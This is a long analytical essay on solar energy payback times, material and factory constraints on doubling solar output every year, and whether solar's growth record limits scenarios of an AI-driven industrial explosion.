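Most published payback times count primary energy, meaning the energy in the coal, gas or other source before a power station converts it. A typical fossil-fuelled power station burns about three units of fuel to produce one unit of electricity. Under this convention, researchers credit a panel with the fuel its electricity would replace, so each kilowatt-hour it generates counts as about three kilowatt-hours of primary energy.

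Suppose a solar power system generates 1,200 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, and building it takes 600 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 600 of heat from burning gas. If each kilowatt-hour of electricity counts as three of primary energy, building the system takes 1,800 + 600 = 2,400 kilowatt-hours of primary energy, and its yearly output counts as 3,600. The payback time is then 2,400/3,600 = 0.67 years, or eight months.

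If an economy runs only on solar power and electric heaters replace the gas one for one, building the system takes 1,200 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which the system needs a full year to generate. This one-year figure is the right one for a solar fleet that has to power its own expansion. The eight-month figure measures how long a panel takes to save as much fuel as people burned to make it.

The difference between the two methods depends on how much of the manufacturing energy is supplied as heat. If factories used only electricity, both methods would give the same payback time, because the factor of three would apply equally to input and output.

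### A solar economy with present technology

In June 2026 Binder added a study of energy to his series. He used the same input-output tables to calculate a payback time for each industry. An industry's payback time is how long it takes to make as much of its own product as its expansion uses, both directly and through its suppliers. As in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he assumed robot workers, round-the-clock factories and no offices.

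| Industry | Payback time, present energy mix (years) | Growth limit (per year) | Payback time, electrified with solar (years) | Growth limit (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 0.08 | 12.3 | 1.57 | 0.64 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.11 | 9.0 | 0.01 | 88.6 |
| Iron and steel | 0.05 | 20.1 | 0.05 | 19.0 |
| Whole economy | – | 1.15 | – | 0.48 |

With the present energy mix, the economy could double in about seven months. If it ran on electricity from solar plants like today's, doubling would take about 1.4 years, so switching to solar would by itself prevent the economy from doubling every year.

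Solar power slows growth for two reasons. First, nearly all the spending on a solar plant comes before it delivers any power, whereas a gas-fired power station needs little equipment for the energy it delivers because most of that energy arrives later as fuel. Second, fuels supply most of the heat for making steel, cement and other materials today, and the electricity industry's payback time of 0.08 years (one month) doesn't include this heat. Once industry runs on electricity, power plants will have to supply that energy too.

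Solar power alone could grow at a rate of up to 0.64 a year, which would double it in 1.1 years. The whole economy grows more slowly than this limit, which counts only the electricity used to build solar plants and leaves out the furnaces, machine tools and trucks that have to multiply along with them.

Binder's payback time of 1.57 years is longer than the roughly one year found in studies of panel factories, though he considers the two broadly consistent. He works backwards from what industries spent in 2017 and follows purchases further up the supply chain. The limit for a yearly doubling is 1.44 years, so only the factory studies' estimate is short enough.

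These results leave out construction delays and consumption. By the same delay formula, an average wait of six months between making equipment and using it would lengthen the solar economy's doubling time from 1.4 to about 1.8 years. If people also consumed half of the output, the doubling time would exceed three years.

Fossil fuels could allow faster growth for a while. Binder dismisses them for long-term growth because they emit carbon dioxide and their reserves are limited. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* answered that companies can already make oil from coal and gas, although they would have to expand production enormously.

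### A power system built to last one year

Binder then asks how short the payback time could become with decades of engineering progress. His main idea is to stop building solar plants to last. Much of the material in a silicon panel protects it from the weather for 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to work long enough to help build the next, much larger generation.

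His panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, around a hundredth the weight of an ordinary glass panel. Machines would roll it out over the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick is enough. In this design, called a tandem cell, the upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures near-infrared.

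Iron-air batteries store energy for the night. Charging them turns iron ore into metallic iron, and letting the iron rust again releases electricity. They return only about 55 percent of the energy put into them, compared with 85 to 90 percent for lithium-ion batteries, but take far less energy to make. Overhead aluminium lines carry the power to the factories.

| Part of the system, with storage and 1,000 km of transmission | Energy to build it (megajoules per watt of average output) |
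|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 0.57 |
| Batteries | 0.17 |
| Total | 0.90 |

One watt is one joule per second, so the system generates 0.90 megajoules per watt in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. That is about 55 times as fast as Binder's figure for present solar power. Most of that energy goes into moving electricity rather than generating it. The payback time would be 1.7 days without storage or long-distance transmission, and 28 days with storage and 3,000 kilometres of lines.

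Binder's calculation is cautious in one respect, because he measures the energy needed to make materials as primary energy but counts only the electricity that the system delivers. Making these materials with electricity would probably take less energy than his figures show.

Chemistry limits how far more efficient factories could reduce the payback time. Turning ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. If every process reached its minimum, the payback time would fall from 10.4 to 3.4 days. Nearly all of the improvement over today's panels comes from using less material.

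### From a ten-day payback to a sixteen-day doubling

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow a doubling every 7.2 days if building factories took no energy and materials arrived instantly. Binder adds this energy and delay to the calculation in stages.

| What the calculation includes | Highest growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to build the power system | 35 | 7 |
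| The same, with processing delays | 29 | 9 |
| Energy to build the power system and its factories, without delays | 20 | 13 |
| Power system and factories, with processing and construction delays | 16 | 16 |

The first delay is the time between using energy on a material and getting power from the finished system. Binder assumes that robots pass materials from step to step without waiting, so this delay averages only 2.4 days. Refining copper and nickel takes about a week, but the system needs little of either metal. Much of the delay is the wait for sunrise after a new field of panels is ready.

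The factories matter more. Building an aluminium smelting pot takes about 2.6 terajoules (a terajoule is a million megajoules), and the aluminium it makes in a year takes 62 terajoules to produce, so about 16 days of output takes as much energy as building the pot. Spread over many years of output, the construction energy would hardly matter. But when the economy grows at a rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old, so its construction energy has to be spread over correspondingly less output.

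The total payback time therefore rises with the growth rate. If T₀ is the payback time without factories, and C is the sum over all processes of their direct contribution to T₀ multiplied by the time each factory needs to process its own construction energy, the limit is

g (T₀ + gC) = 1.

For this system, T₀ is 10.4 days and C is 154 days squared. Solving the equation gives a growth rate g of 0.054 a day, or 20 a year, and a doubling time of 13 days. Aluminium smelting accounts for almost a third of C.

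Construction delays lengthen this to 16 days, or 23 days for the version without storage, which needs thicker power lines to carry the midday peak. Binder also varied the delay at each link in the supply chain and found that even with 12 days per link, all four versions he examined could double within about a month.

These results assume lighter factories than today's. When Binder applied the equipment needs of today's industries to the same power system, the doubling time rose from 13 to 32 days, not counting delays.

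These estimates also depend on fast construction. Binder used an AI model, Claude, to estimate building times of two to three weeks for most plants and up to five weeks for the hottest furnaces. If every plant took 168 days, like Tesla's Shanghai factory, and builders used energy evenly over that time, the same kind of calculation would give a doubling time of about a month. That is still far less than a year, so the energy supply could allow yearly doubling even if the estimated building times are much too short.

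### Weather, storage and replacement

Nobody has built this system. Binder assumes that the panels convert 25 percent of sunlight into electricity over a year outdoors. That is the top of the 22 to 25 percent range he expects complete modules to reach. The laboratory record for cells with two perovskite layers is 28 percent. A lower efficiency would change little, because the panels account for only a sixth of the energy in the system.

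Durability is a more serious problem. Moisture damages perovskites, and the design relies on aluminium oxide barriers with a combined thickness of two thousandths of a millimetre to keep it out. If these failed, manufacturers might have to go back to glass. A two-millimetre sheet weighs 5 kilograms per square metre and takes roughly 50 megajoules to make, twelve times the energy needed for the whole film. Adding it would raise the payback time from 10 to about 32 days. Glass-covered perovskite panels would still have a far shorter payback time than silicon ones, provided that the perovskite itself lasted a year.

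The batteries are also unproven. Binder considers the durability of their catalyst the biggest open assumption about the storage design. Researchers have shown that the catalyst works for hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year. With a simpler catalyst, the batteries would return only slightly less of the stored energy, about 50 percent instead of 55 percent.

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the four hours of battery storage assumed in Binder's earlier solar estimate is "not nearly enough" for reliable power. Judging by its battery figures, the redesigned system can store about 13 hours of average output, which covers the night but not a run of cloudy days. Each extra day of storage would add almost four days to the payback time, so a three-day reserve would roughly double it.

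Yearly replacement takes little energy. A system that has a payback time of 10.4 days and lasts one year generates 35 times the energy used to build it, compared with 25 times for a silicon system that has a payback time of one year and lasts 25 years. On energy alone, the system replaced yearly would be the better choice even in an economy that didn't grow.

Replacing the film would take an enormous amount of work, however. Meeting the world's present electricity demand would take about 130,000 square kilometres of it, roughly the area of Greece. Once growth stopped, machines would have to remove and replace more than 350 square kilometres every day, leaving about 13 million tonnes of used film a year to deal with, some of it containing lead. At today's wages, this work would probably make the system far too expensive, so the design needs cheap robots. Binder also argues for cheap, disposable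 infrastructure in his interview with Moorhouse.

### Scarce elements and robot labour

Binder compares the materials for his system with known reserves, the deposits that companies can mine profitably today. Caesium and iodine, both used in the perovskite layers, would run short before the system reached 100 TW of average output, about five times the world's present energy use from all sources. Tin would run short near 1,000 TW. He notes that the sea contains far more iodine than these reserves, and that other perovskites might not need caesium.

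His comparison covers building the system once, but replacing it every year makes the shortage much more urgent. A system of 18 TW, close to the world's present energy use, would contain about 60,000 tonnes of caesium, and reserves are at most 190,000 tonnes. Without recycling, three years of replacement would nearly exhaust them. Iodine reserves would last about four years. The design therefore needs either very thorough recycling or different materials long before it covers the deserts.

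Lack of land would also end growth at this speed in about four and a half months. Reaching 6,000 TW would cover all the land on Earth with solar panels, and getting there from 18 TW takes 8.4 doublings of 16 days each.

The supply of robots could limit the system from the start, since the world makes about 17,000 humanoid robots a year. Binder assumes that a robot using one kilowatt puts up a transmission tower in the time a human crew would take, about 24 hours of work per tonne. Enough towers for the world's present electricity demand would weigh about 45 million tonnes. Almost three million robots would have to work day and night to erect them within one 16-day doubling, and millions more would have to install batteries and run the mines and factories.

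Binder's calculation includes the energy to build these machines, but not the time needed to expand production of their motors and chips. He acknowledges that complex machinery has longer supply chains than power lines or plastic film and could limit growth more tightly.

A year earlier, one reader of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* had argued that the energy payback time of solar panels would keep self-copying factories from doubling as fast as Forethought suggested. Another replied that no law of physics requires energy payback to take a year rather than a day or two, since duckweed, a small floating plant, can double that quickly on sunlight alone. Binder's design supports the second reader on the physics. But he also points out that algae, which can double in hours, don't generate electricity or send energy over long distances, and most of the energy in his system goes into long-distance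 transmission.

Even if solar power returned the energy used to build it in ten days, the rest of the economy could not double in weeks. When Binder makes energy free in his model of present industry, the maximum growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling every five and a half months. The industries that make machine tools, steel and other equipment are then the slowest to expand.

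## What doubling solar output every year would require

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, which is just short enough for a fleet that doubles every year. Panels also require factories, metals, glass, land and money. The example below starts from the 0.7 TW the world installed in 2025. One path grows by 30 percent a year for five years, and the other doubles every year. The years are numbered rather than dated because installations are probably falling in 2026.

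### Five years at 30 percent and five doublings

Average output is installed capacity at the end of the year multiplied by a capacity factor of 13 percent.

| Year | 30% path: installed in the year (TW) | In service (TW) | Average output (TW) | Doubling path: installed in the year (TW) | In service (TW) | Average output (TW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
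| 1 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 1.1 | 11.2 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 1.5 | 22.4 | 46.4 | 6.0 |

The panels in service at the end of 2025 can meet close to 10.5 percent of the world's electricity demand, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA PVPS: Global Solar PV Installations Near 700 GW In 2025*. World demand therefore averages about 3.7 TW. If annual panel production grew 30 percent a year, solar could supply 40 percent of that demand after five years. If production doubled every year, solar could supply 164 percent after five years, passing total present demand during the fifth.

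Much of that electricity would go back into making panels. With an energy payback time of one year, making the 22.4 TW of panels produced in year 5 would take nearly two thirds of the electricity the fleet generated that year.

The 30 percent path is already ambitious. Jäger-Waldau (2026) writes in *Snapshot of photovoltaics* that the annual market would have to reach 2.25 TW by 2030 to put the world on track for a fully renewable energy system by 2050, and that current trends fall short. The doubling path passes 2.25 TW in its second year.

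### The first doubling from idle factories

Existing factories could supply most of the first doubling. The share depends on the production stage with the least spare capacity, which is now wafers. Jäger-Waldau, of the European Commission's research centre, estimates each stage's capacity at the end of 2025. ITRPV (2026), a yearly technology survey organised by the German engineering association VDMA, gives lower figures.

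| Stage | Capacity according to Jäger-Waldau (GW a year) | Capacity according to ITRPV (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 1,763 | more than 1,230 |
| Wafers | 1,358 | more than 1,230 |
| Cells | 1,584 | 1,260 |
| Modules | 1,635 | 1,460 |

Estimates of what these factories made in 2025 differ too. ITRPV puts module shipments at 706 GW, Kaizuka and Okazaki put module production at 810 GW, and Jäger-Waldau puts cell production at 878 GW. Chinese wafer output suggests the lowest figure is the most accurate. Xiao (2025), in *Chinese polysilicon production has recorded its first decline in 12 years*, reports that China made about 567 GW of wafers from January to October, a rate of 680 GW a year. China makes nearly all the world's wafers, so world output was probably around 700 GW. Cell makers couldn't have made 878 GW of cells from that without drawing down very large stocks of wafers.

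Wafer factories running at full capacity could multiply output by 1.8 to 1.9 if it was 700 GW, but by only 1.5 if it was 878 GW. Factories also stop for maintenance, and some old lines can't compete at today's prices, though a few would become profitable again if demand doubled and panel prices rose. Using idle factories would probably fall somewhat short of doubling output, so manufacturers would need some new wafer lines even in year 1.

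After that, the spare capacity is gone. To raise output from 1.4 to 2.8 TW, manufacturers would have to build as much factory capacity as already exists, and the next doubling would require building twice that amount. The most module capacity they have added in one year is 386 GW, in 2023. Year 2 of the doubling path would require adding 3.6 times that much, and year 5 would require adding 29 times as much.

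### Materials, land and money year by year

The next table multiplies each year's installations on the doubling path by the amounts that panels need today.

| | Needed per GW | Year 1 (1.4 TW) | Year 2 (2.8 TW) | Year 3 (5.6 TW) | Year 4 (11.2 TW) | Year 5 (22.4 TW) | World total for comparison | First year above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon (million tonnes) | 2,100 t | 2.9 | 5.9 | 12 | 24 | 47 | 1.4 made; capacity 3.7 | 1; capacity in 2 |
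| Silver (thousand tonnes) | 10.3 t | 14 | 29 | 57 | 115 | 230 | 26 mined | 2 |
| Copper (million tonnes) | about 4,500 t | 6 | 13 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 23 mined | 3 |
| Glass (million tonnes) | about 43,000 t | 60 | 120 | 240 | 480 | 950 | roughly 150 made | 3 |
| Land (thousand km²) | about 13 km² | 18 | 36 | 71 | 143 | 286 | 149,000 (all land) | about 13 |
| New factories ($ billion) | 0.17 | little | 240 | 480 | 950 | 1,900 | 436 (all solar investment in 2025) | 3 |

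The polysilicon figure follows from Jäger-Waldau's estimate that plants with a capacity of 3.7 million tonnes could supply 1,763 GW of cells. Thunder Said Energy's *Global polysilicon production capacity?* puts 2025 production at a little over 1.4 million tonnes, far below capacity.

No published figure for copper per watt fits the example exactly, but a recent study gives a good idea. *Primary and Secondary Material Flows for the Future Global Deployment* (Abdelbaky, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models silicon solar growing to between 29 and 75 TW in 2050 and projects that it will use 145 to 280 million tonnes of copper from 2025 on, or roughly 4 to 5 grams for each watt added. Because the model assumes that panels and wiring will need less material over time, today's amount is probably towards the upper end of that range. At 4 grams per watt, solar's copper demand would be just below present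 mine output in year 3 and exceed it in year 4.

The glass estimate starts from panel area. ITRPV gives an efficiency of 23.5 percent for the usual type of module, which means 235 watts per square metre, or 4.3 square kilometres of panel per gigawatt. Kaizuka and Okazaki report that 80 percent of modules now have glass on both sides. Two sheets, each two millimetres thick, weigh 10 kilograms per square metre, or 43 grams per watt. The figure for world output of all kinds of glass is rough, but any total between 120 and 240 million tonnes gives the same answer, year 3.

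TaiyangNews reports that IRENA expects solar to need more than 31 million tonnes of materials a year by 2030, with glass the largest part. In the scenario TaiyangNews quotes, the world adds about 0.5 TW a year until then, so each watt takes about 59 grams of material. Glass at 43 grams per watt would be a plausible share of that total.

The table assumes three square metres of ground for each square metre of panel, because rows need gaps to keep them from shading one another. It also assumes that every panel is on the ground, although about two fifths of new capacity in 2025, 288 GW, was distributed, much of it on roofs, according to IEA PVPS. Even with these assumptions, the panels from all five years would take up about the area of France, less than half a percent of the world's land. The world would run out of land only around year 13, but it would run out of suitable land close to users,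 with a permit, much earlier.

The factory figures use the cost of JinkoSolar's complex, $0.14 per watt of yearly capacity, plus $0.025 per watt for polysilicon plants. The polysilicon figure assumes that these plants also cost a fifth of the 2014 American price. At the cost per watt of Tesla's planned Texas factory, the factories for year 2 would cost about $1.1 trillion instead of $240 billion.

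Building solar plants costs much more than building the factories that make the panels. Jäger-Waldau puts investment in solar at $436 billion in 2025 for 697 GW, or 63 cents per watt. At that price, the 22.4 TW of year 5 would cost $14 trillion, about 12 percent of present world GDP. Installed capacity would double four times by then, so if the cost per watt fell 20 percent with each doubling, the total would drop by nearly three fifths, to $5.8 trillion. That saving would be doubtful if silver or copper prices soared.

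Growth of 30 percent a year would reach some of these limits too, but later. Producing 2.6 TW of panels in year 5 would take 5.5 million tonnes of polysilicon and about half as much copper as the world now produces. At today's use per watt, it would also take slightly more silver than the world's mines now produce.

### Replacing silver with copper

Cell makers print thin lines of silver paste on each cell to collect the current. *Challenges for the future of tandem photovoltaics* (2021) called the price and availability of silver the main obstacle to making more silicon modules, when solar used 9.8 percent of the world's supply. By ITRPV's estimate, the modules shipped in 2025 contained 7,244 tonnes of silver, or 21.4 percent of the world's supply.

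That estimate may be high. pv magazine USA's *Silver demand from PV industry expected to drop 19% this year* (2026) cites the consultancy Metals Focus, which estimates that the solar industry used 186.6 million ounces (5,800 tonnes) of silver in 2025. That is a lower rate, 8.2 milligrams per watt, at which silver demand on the doubling path would exceed current mine output in year 3, one year later than in the table.

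Silver mine output responds weakly to price. The average price rose by 42 percent in 2025, but mine output rose by only 3 percent, to 846.6 million ounces (26,300 tonnes), and Metals Focus expects no growth in 2026, according to the Silver Institute's *Silver Market in a Deficit for Fifth Straight Year* (2026). Much of the world's silver is a by-product of lead, zinc, copper and gold mining, so its output depends largely on demand for those metals. Recycling adds 6,100 tonnes a year.

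Manufacturers have a strong reason to use less silver. ITRPV calculates that at the June 2026 price of $2,452 a kilogram, the silver in a cell costs about 2.5 cents per watt, compared with about 1 cent for the polysilicon. The survey's respondents expect the most common cell type, TOPCon, to need 6.3 milligrams of silver per watt in ten years, down from about 10 now. If solar output doubled every year, that reduction would offset only about eight months of growth.

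In general, if a manufacturer cuts the use of a material by a factor k, demand for it returns to its old level after

log₂ k years

of yearly doubling. Halving the use of silver therefore gains one year. At 30 percent growth it would gain 2.6 years.

Copper could replace nearly all of the silver. *Silver Consumption in TOPCon Solar Cells Reduced by Factor 10*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE, describes using a laser to open fine lines in the cell's surface, then depositing nickel, copper and a little silver from a chemical bath. The nickel keeps copper from migrating into the cell and damaging it, and the silver protects the copper from oxidation. The cells needed 1.1 milligrams of silver per watt and were 24 percent efficient, the same as cells with ordinary printed contacts. The researchers made them in batches on industrial pilot equipment, including one batch of 186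 cells, and modules built from them did well in standard ageing tests.

At 1.1 milligrams of silver per watt, the 22.4 TW of year 5 would take 24,600 tonnes, just under present mine output. The copper in the contacts would add only a few milligrams per watt to the 4 or 5 grams in cables and inverters.

Fast growth makes such a change easier in one way, because most factories are new. If all existing lines kept using silver paste and every line built for year 2 or later used copper plating, the old lines would still use 14,400 tonnes of silver a year. Total silver use would be 16,000 tonnes in year 2 and 25,000 in year 4. It would pass mine output only in year 5, at about 37,000 tonnes, unless manufacturers also converted the old lines.

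This works only if plating is ready for mass production before year 2. Sven Kluska, who leads the Fraunhofer group, says it could be firmly established within two to three years. Other routes are closer to the market. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) reports copper contacts that perform within 1 percent of silver ones on heterojunction cells, a less common type. According to Kaizuka and Okazaki, the Chinese manufacturer LONGi planned to start mass production with copper contacts in the second quarter of 2026. A paste supplier told pv magazine that 2026 would be the first year of large-scale production with high-copper paste.

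Suppliers have an interest in saying so. *Progress and Expected Performance of Silver-Free Solar Cells Amid Soaring Silver Prices*, from the Chinese metals information service SMM, says that most installed cells still use pure silver paste, that the copper alternatives are in small-scale testing, and that judging their stability would take at least five years of practical use. At today's growth rates, manufacturers can wait for some of that evidence. If output doubled every year, 43 TW of panels would be installed during those five years.

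### Copper, glass and the limits of substitution

Copper itself is harder to replace. Abdelbaky and colleagues think it could be the biggest bottleneck for solar. In their scenarios, solar's demand for copper peaks in the mid-2040s at 7 to 15 million tonnes a year, or 30 to 65 percent of what mines produce today. Doubling solar output every year would take 13 million tonnes in the second year. Copper mining capacity grows by about 3 percent a year, and at that rate would take 23 years to double.

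About three quarters of the copper in a solar system is in the cables. Aluminium can replace it in many of them, as it already does in overhead power lines, though the cables have to be thicker. But Abdelbaky and colleagues expect solar to need 510 to 1,100 million tonnes of aluminium by 2050 even without that change, mostly for mounting structures. That is 15 to 19 grams per watt, which would come to more than 300 million tonnes in year 5 of the doubling path.

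Changing the type of cell would help with some materials but not others. Heterojunction cells use indium, a rare metal, in their transparent layers. Because indium is so scarce, Abdelbaky and colleagues think cells containing it must stay well below 20 percent of the market once the world makes terawatts of panels a year. TOPCon cells mostly avoid this problem.

Thin-film cells made entirely of perovskite would need no polysilicon. *The Resource Demand of Terawatt-Scale Perovskite Tandem Photovoltaics* (2023) calculates that all the layers of such a cell weigh about 30,000 tonnes per terawatt, compared with 2.1 million tonnes of polysilicon for silicon cells. But the need for wiring, mounts and frames is nearly the same for any type of cell, according to the paper, which also warns about the supply of glass. The doubling path would therefore still need all the world's copper and glass in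 year 3, unless engineers also redesigned the rest of the system, as Binder does with his plastic film and aluminium lines.

Recycling can't keep up with fast growth. Abdelbaky and colleagues estimate that silver from discarded panels could meet 30 to 45 percent of solar's demand for silver between 2025 and 2050. On the doubling path, however, the panels that turn 25 in year 5 would date from around 2005, when the world installed 1.4 GW. If the design hadn't changed, the new panels made in year 5 would need 16,000 times as much material as those old panels contain.

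Solar output could keep growing even after it needs all of the present output of some material, because mines can expand and other users can switch to something else. Glass is made from sand and other common minerals, so its output depends mainly on how fast companies can build furnaces. But material supply would have to start growing much faster immediately. Once solar takes most of the world's copper, copper supply for all uses would have to double almost every year too. *Metals Production Requirements for Rapid Photovoltaics Deployment* (2015) examined how fast metal production would have to grow, not only how much metal exists.

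### Building for four times today's output

Suppose a plant takes two years to build and output doubles every year. Plants that investors order today will open when total output is four times its present level. Existing plants will supply a quarter of that output, and plants ordered a year ago will supply another quarter. This year's orders must supply the remaining half, which is twice the output of all the plants now running.

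At that point they would have three times today's capacity under construction. With a construction time of τ years, the figure is

2^τ − 1

times today's capacity. For a three-year plant it is 7 times, and for a project that takes ten years it is 1,023 times.

Polysilicon plants take at least 18 months to build, so any ordered at the start of year 1 would open halfway through year 2 at the earliest. Until then, existing plants could supply enough polysilicon for about 1.8 TW of cells a year, and the 560,000 tonnes that Chinese producers had in stock in October 2026 would be enough for another 0.3 TW, which together is well short of 2.8 TW.

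Thinner wafers and finer saw cuts could close the gap. ITRPV's respondents expect silicon use to fall to about 1.3 grams per watt in ten years. At that rate, existing plants could supply enough silicon for about 2.8 TW of panels, the amount needed in year 2. But the industry would have to make ten years of expected progress in one year, and it could make that saving only once. By year 3, it would need twice as many polysilicon plants, even with the thinner wafers and finer cuts.

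Wafer, cell and module factories are quicker to build. Chinese builders usually finish one in 10 to 12 months, so construction could just about keep pace with annual doubling, provided the makers of crystal pullers, saws and printing machines also doubled their output every year.

Mines and high-voltage lines take much longer. In Western countries, both often take ten years or more from proposal to operation, much of it spent on surveys, permits and disputes. At that pace, a mine proposed in year 1 would contribute nothing to the five-year path. All the extra copper and silver would have to come from expanding existing mines, from stocks, or from other users.

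Developers can avoid some power lines by putting new electricity users, such as data centres or industrial zones, next to the panels. They would still need cables, transformers and batteries on site. The world already spent $483 billion on power grids in 2025, more than it spent on solar plants, according to Jäger-Waldau.

A planner who started all of these projects years ahead could in principle meet the deadlines, but overestimating demand would be enormously expensive. If investors were building factories with three times today's capacity and demand then stopped growing, they would end up with four times the capacity needed, a far worse glut than in 2024.

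### Robots on the building site

Robots have begun to speed up panel installation, one part of building a solar farm. Maximo, a robotics company owned by the American power company AES, has installed 100 MW of panels at the Bellefield solar project in southern California. Future Timeline's *Robots double the speed of solar farm construction* (2026) describes a fleet of four robots that use cameras and an arm to lift, position and secure modules alongside technicians. Crews installed up to 24 modules per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region. These figures come from AES, and the installation rate probably reflects good days rather than the average.

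The robots speed up module placement, but they don't level the ground, drive the posts, lay cables or connect the plant to the grid. They also don't shorten the years a project may wait for a permit or a grid connection. If placing modules were a quarter of the work on site, doing it twice as fast would save an eighth of the total work.

Placing the modules would not take many people, even if output doubled every year. At 600 watts per module, 22.4 TW is 37 billion modules. If each worker placed 24 modules an hour and worked 2,000 hours a year, about 780,000 workers could place them all. At half that speed, it would take about 1.6 million. China, India or the United States could each supply that many workers, though training them within a year would be difficult.

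AES's Maximo robots had installed nearly 10 MW of panels by 2024 and have now installed 100 MW. AES plans to use them for 5 GW of projects over the next few years. That would be very fast growth, but 5 GW is less than half a percent of the panels the doubling path needs in its first year. Robots would save more time if they could also do the groundwork and wiring. If they could build polysilicon plants or open mines, they would save time on the steps where the doubling path leaves the least.

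## Whether the solar record is a ceiling on faster growth

Solar installations grew by an average of 38 percent a year from 2000 to 2025, while the AI scenarios need about 100 percent. Whether this gap counts against the scenarios depends on why solar didn't grow faster.

The argument that solar's growth is a ceiling starts from the industry's advantages. Governments paid for the early demand, Chinese state banks lent freely, and manufacturers made the same simple product billions of times. If an industry with all that help took two years to double, a whole economy ought to take longer, because it also has to build mines, power lines and machine-tool factories. One reader of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's recommended plan, makes a similar argument from the history of companies. SpaceX is older than Facebook and Reddit but is only now reaching the stock market, which the reader, who has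 spent a lot of time in industrial plants, attributes to the slower pace of physical work. By the same reasoning, a robotics company founded today would mature around 2040.

People who expect an industrial explosion reply that constraints slowed solar's growth. Binder considers labour the main constraint on today's economy. Extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could build its own workers could put most of its output into growth. Solar manufacturers also had to find customers, credit and permits, and a fully automated economy might obtain all three much more easily.

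### When customers set the pace and when factories did

The table divides the solar record into periods by whether customers or polysilicon were scarcer. The growth rates come from Masson and colleagues' module production figures, which measure factory output more directly than installation figures do.

| Period | Main limit on growth | Average yearly growth in module production | Doubling time (years) |
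|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | customers | 41% | 2.0 |
| 2003–2008 | polysilicon | 60% | 1.5 |
| 2008–2012 | mostly customers | 51% | 1.7 |
| 2012–2020 | customers | 22% | 3.5 |
| 2020–2022 | polysilicon | 46% | 1.8 |
| 2022–2024 | customers | 38% | 2.1 |

Demand was the main limit on growth in about 18 of the 25 years to 2025, so the long-run average growth rate is a poor measure of how fast factories could have multiplied. But growth was not dramatically faster in the other seven years. Production doubled every 1.5 to 1.8 years when polysilicon was scarce, and the growth rate for 2003–2008 is somewhat overstated because the statistics began to cover more countries during that time.

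Even during the shortages, investors built only what they expected to sell. Polysilicon producers held back in the mid-2000s because a slump had hurt them and solar firms had refused long contracts. In 2021 they were earning enough to take the risk, and their capacity, measured in panels, grew by 96 percent in 2022 and 92 percent in 2023. This is the best evidence in the solar record that a heavy industry can nearly double every year when its owners feel sure of their profits, though the growth lasted two years and ended in a glut.

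Banks and shareholders paid for solar manufacturers to grow well beyond what profits could finance, so money limited the industry less than one might expect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects the same for robots. It estimates that a robot could earn the cost of another in about six months, but expects outside investors to fund faster growth than that, until the only limit is how fast factories can build robots. Solar manufacturing twice grew until physical production was the limit, and both times it had to wait for polysilicon plants.

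There is little sign that a shortage of workers slowed solar's growth. Robots would have made panels cheaper and so attracted more buyers, but more labor would not have increased the polysilicon output of existing plants. Automation would have helped most by shortening construction and, if the owner of the factories also used the power, by removing the need to find a buyer for every panel.

### Whether growth slows with size

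Growth in annual solar installations slowed in the 2010s but picked up again after 2020, so the growth rate has not fallen steadily as the industry has grown. In 2023, installations nearly doubled from 242 GW, which was already about 1,200 times the amount installed in 2000. The full history may still turn out to fit an S-curve, but the industry's size alone doesn't explain its pace so far.

Robots show a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, from a tiny base, while production of industrial robot arms, at 570,000 a year, takes about eight years to double. But factories make 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners, and their production doubles every three and a half years. Production of robot arms grows slowly because they serve an old market, though growth sped up in the 2010s, when Chinese manufacturing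 expanded.

Growth becomes harder when an industry gets large compared with its suppliers. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of AI data centres, which consume about 1 percent of the world's electricity today. If their consumption doubled every year, the increase in the eighth year alone would exceed the world's current electricity generation.

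An economy in which every industry grows together might avoid this. 80,000 Hours assumes constant returns to scale, a common assumption in economics that twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories can make about twice as much. Mining is an exception, because companies dig up the best ore first. Binder answers that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in mining costs would do little to slow growth.

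The solar record can't show whether constant returns would hold in an economy doubling every year. World spending on solar plants in 2025 was less than half a percent of world GDP, so the industry has never been large enough to strain most of its suppliers.

### One product and a whole economy

Solar manufacturing also benefited from being small, because it could buy machines, glass and power from an economy hundreds of times larger. In the earlier example with two industries, machines and electricity, the whole economy doubled in 1.1 years. If the machine industry could buy all its electricity from outside, it would double in 0.7 years.

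With the same technology, an industry that has outside suppliers can grow at least as fast as an economy that has to supply itself. Solar's growth rate would therefore be a ceiling for such an economy if solar had grown as fast as its factories allowed, but demand for panels was usually the limit. Even then, the ceiling would apply only to an economy using the same technology, and robots that build factories day and night are a different technology.

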